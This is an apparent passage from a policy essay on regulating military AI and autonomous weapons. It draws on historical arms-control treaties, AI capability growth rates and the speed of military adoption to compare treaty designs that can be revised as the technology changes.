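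The early ban on explosive bullets was extended more quickly. In 1868, 19 European states promised not to use small explosive bullets against each other. Britain later made the dum-dum, a bullet that expanded inside the body, and argued that the promise did not cover it because it did not explode. Other governments thought the dum-dum broke the spirit of the rule, and in 1899 they banned expanding bullets too. Some of them probably also wanted to take a useful weapon away from Britain. Britain accepted the ban in 1907.

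| Early rule | State of the technology at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | In existence but not in wide use | States extended the ban to expanding bullets |
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Crude and inaccurate | The ban lapsed as aircraft improved |
| Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, 1971 | Possible, but submarines did the job better | No known violation |
| Hostile weather modification, 1977 | Tried in Vietnam and Laos with modest results | No return to wartime cloud seeding on that scale |
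| Blinding lasers, 1995 | On sale but unused in battle | The ban has largely held |

Early action helped in several of these cases, but armies' expectations of the weapon seem to have mattered more. The British reversal on balloons especially complicates any general rule about timing. Britain's view of its own advantage changed within eight years, so a government that refuses limits today may want them later, when its rivals may have lost interest.

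### How fast AI improves and how fast armies adopt it

Neil Renic, a peace researcher, distinguishes between rules made before anyone uses a weapon in battle, those made while its use is new and limited, and those made after long and wide use. Armed forces are already using weapons with some autonomy, so negotiators can no longer make the first kind of rule for them and may be running out of time to make the second.

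METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months for METR's mostly software tasks. If this continued through the two-year mandate on autonomous weapons, the length would double about 6.7 times (24 ÷ 3.6), growing about a hundredfold. If models could do a day's work at the start of the mandate, they could do several months' work by the end.

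These figures are for software work and provide little direct evidence about weapons. A drone also needs batteries, sensors and a factory, and an army would want a targeting system to succeed much more than half the time. The trend could also slow down. Even if each doubling took seven months, however, two years would bring a roughly elevenfold increase, which is a lot for a treaty to anticipate. Negotiation is also only part of the delay, since the laser protocol took almost three years to come into force after its adoption.

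Shaw and colleagues conclude that AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can design rules. Perry World House replies that a new model brings little military advantage until armed forces integrate it, which takes years.

The evidence on how quickly armed forces adopt new technology is mixed. Some parts are slow. Until 2019 a system that carried messages to American nuclear forces still used eight-inch floppy disks. But the Pentagon started Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse drone footage, in April 2017, and analysts were using it against Islamic State by that December. In 2024–25 NATO took only six months from stating its requirements to buying a later version of Maven. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to make the newest commercial models available to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release.

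A 30-day target for access does not mean that a brigade will fight differently a month later, so Perry World House is probably right about military advantage. But the danger may come sooner than the advantage. An army can install a model in weeks, but learning when not to trust it may take years. Slow absorption adds to the risk because the army has the system during those years without the habits that would make it safer.

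The reply is strongest for nuclear command and control, where governments replace equipment slowly and have good reason to test it thoroughly. It is weaker for the conventional systems that choose targets and summarise intelligence. Those systems also supply information to nuclear commanders, so adopting them quickly can affect nuclear command and control even if its own equipment changes slowly.

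States also have more than one opportunity to set rules. HCSS's *Shifting sands of strategic stability* (2022) assesses emerging technologies at four stages: production, proliferation, deployment and employment. It is too late to stop states from producing autonomous drones, but they could still agree not to sell them to armed groups, not to station them near nuclear bases, or not to use them against people.

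### Agreements that can change

Collingridge's own answer to the dilemma was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Treaty writers can do this in several ways, which differ in one important respect: what happens when governments cannot agree on a correction.

| Design | Example | What happens if governments later disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Balloon ban | The rule ends |
| Scheduled review | Non-Proliferation Treaty conferences | The old rule continues |
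| Annex that members can change without ratification | Chemical Weapons Convention lists | The old list continues, unless enough members vote to change it |
| Automatic adjustment | A compute threshold that falls every three months | The rule gets stricter on schedule |
| Rule written by effect | Blinding laser protocol | The rule continues, but states may dispute what it covers |

An expiry date makes a rule easier to agree to, because governments know they can get out, but it also lets the countries gaining most from the technology end the rule by doing nothing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a better design. After 25 years, its members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period, and in 1995 they made it permanent. The long first term gave states time to set up inspections and get used to the treaty. For AI, 25 years is far too long to leave a technical rule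 unchanged, but it might suit a simple prohibition, such as a ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons.

Treaty reviews can work by giving governments an occasion to act. States adopted the laser protocol at the first review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, just after the weapons had gone on sale. But a review cannot make members agree, as the last three Non-Proliferation Treaty review conferences showed. A five-year review cycle is also slow for AI. A small technical body that meets every few months would suit AI better, leaving political disputes to the larger conferences. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* similarly calls for standing institutions that can anticipate problems instead of reacting to them.

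Annexes are the most practical way to keep a treaty's technical details up to date. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, if the executive council recommends a change to the lists of chemicals, the change takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days. If a member does object, the full conference decides. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, goes further. Its members can speed up cuts in chemicals already on its list by a two-thirds vote, which also binds those who voted against, but adding a new chemical requires ratification.

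A treaty on AI in early-warning systems could divide its rules in the same way. Governments would ratify the principle that officers must be able to check the original sensor data, and put the required tests in an annex that experts could revise as the models change, without constantly renegotiating the principle. Voting on revisions would not help much in a treaty between two or three rivals, though, because none of them would let the others outvote it on nuclear weapons, so the annex would save time on ratification but not on bargaining.

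Rules based on a weapon's effects need fewer revisions as technology changes. The laser protocol concerns permanent blindness and sets no limits on wavelength or power, so a better laser does not make it obsolete. The Chemical Weapons Convention is similarly durable because it defines chemical weapons by their purpose. A rule for autonomous weapons might require that a person be able to cancel an attack until it becomes physically impossible to stop. This rule would apply regardless of the weapon's software, although a rival could rarely check compliance in advance.

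CNAS found that clear rules are easier to keep, but *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) argues that trying to remove legal ambiguity can make a rule harder to apply to new technologies. The study includes an experiment in which participants spent a combined 10,000 hours defending their professional legal opinions, and it examines the legal impact of Novichok and "super tear gas". The dum-dum, an expanding bullet, illustrates the problem, because the clear meaning of "explosive" gave Britain its argument that the bullet was legal.

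Vague wording can fail as well, as the Reagan administration's reading of the ABM Treaty showed. The best compromise is probably to define the forbidden result exactly and the means broadly. "No machine may start a nuclear launch" is fairly clear and does not depend on how the machine works. "Meaningful human control" is broad about both, so two governments could sign it while expecting different conduct from their officers. An annex could list what those officers must be able to see and do, and remain in force until the parties replaced it. Governments that distrust each other may still hesitate to ratify a treaty whose details can change, so the first version of the annex would have to be acceptable even if they never agreed on a second.
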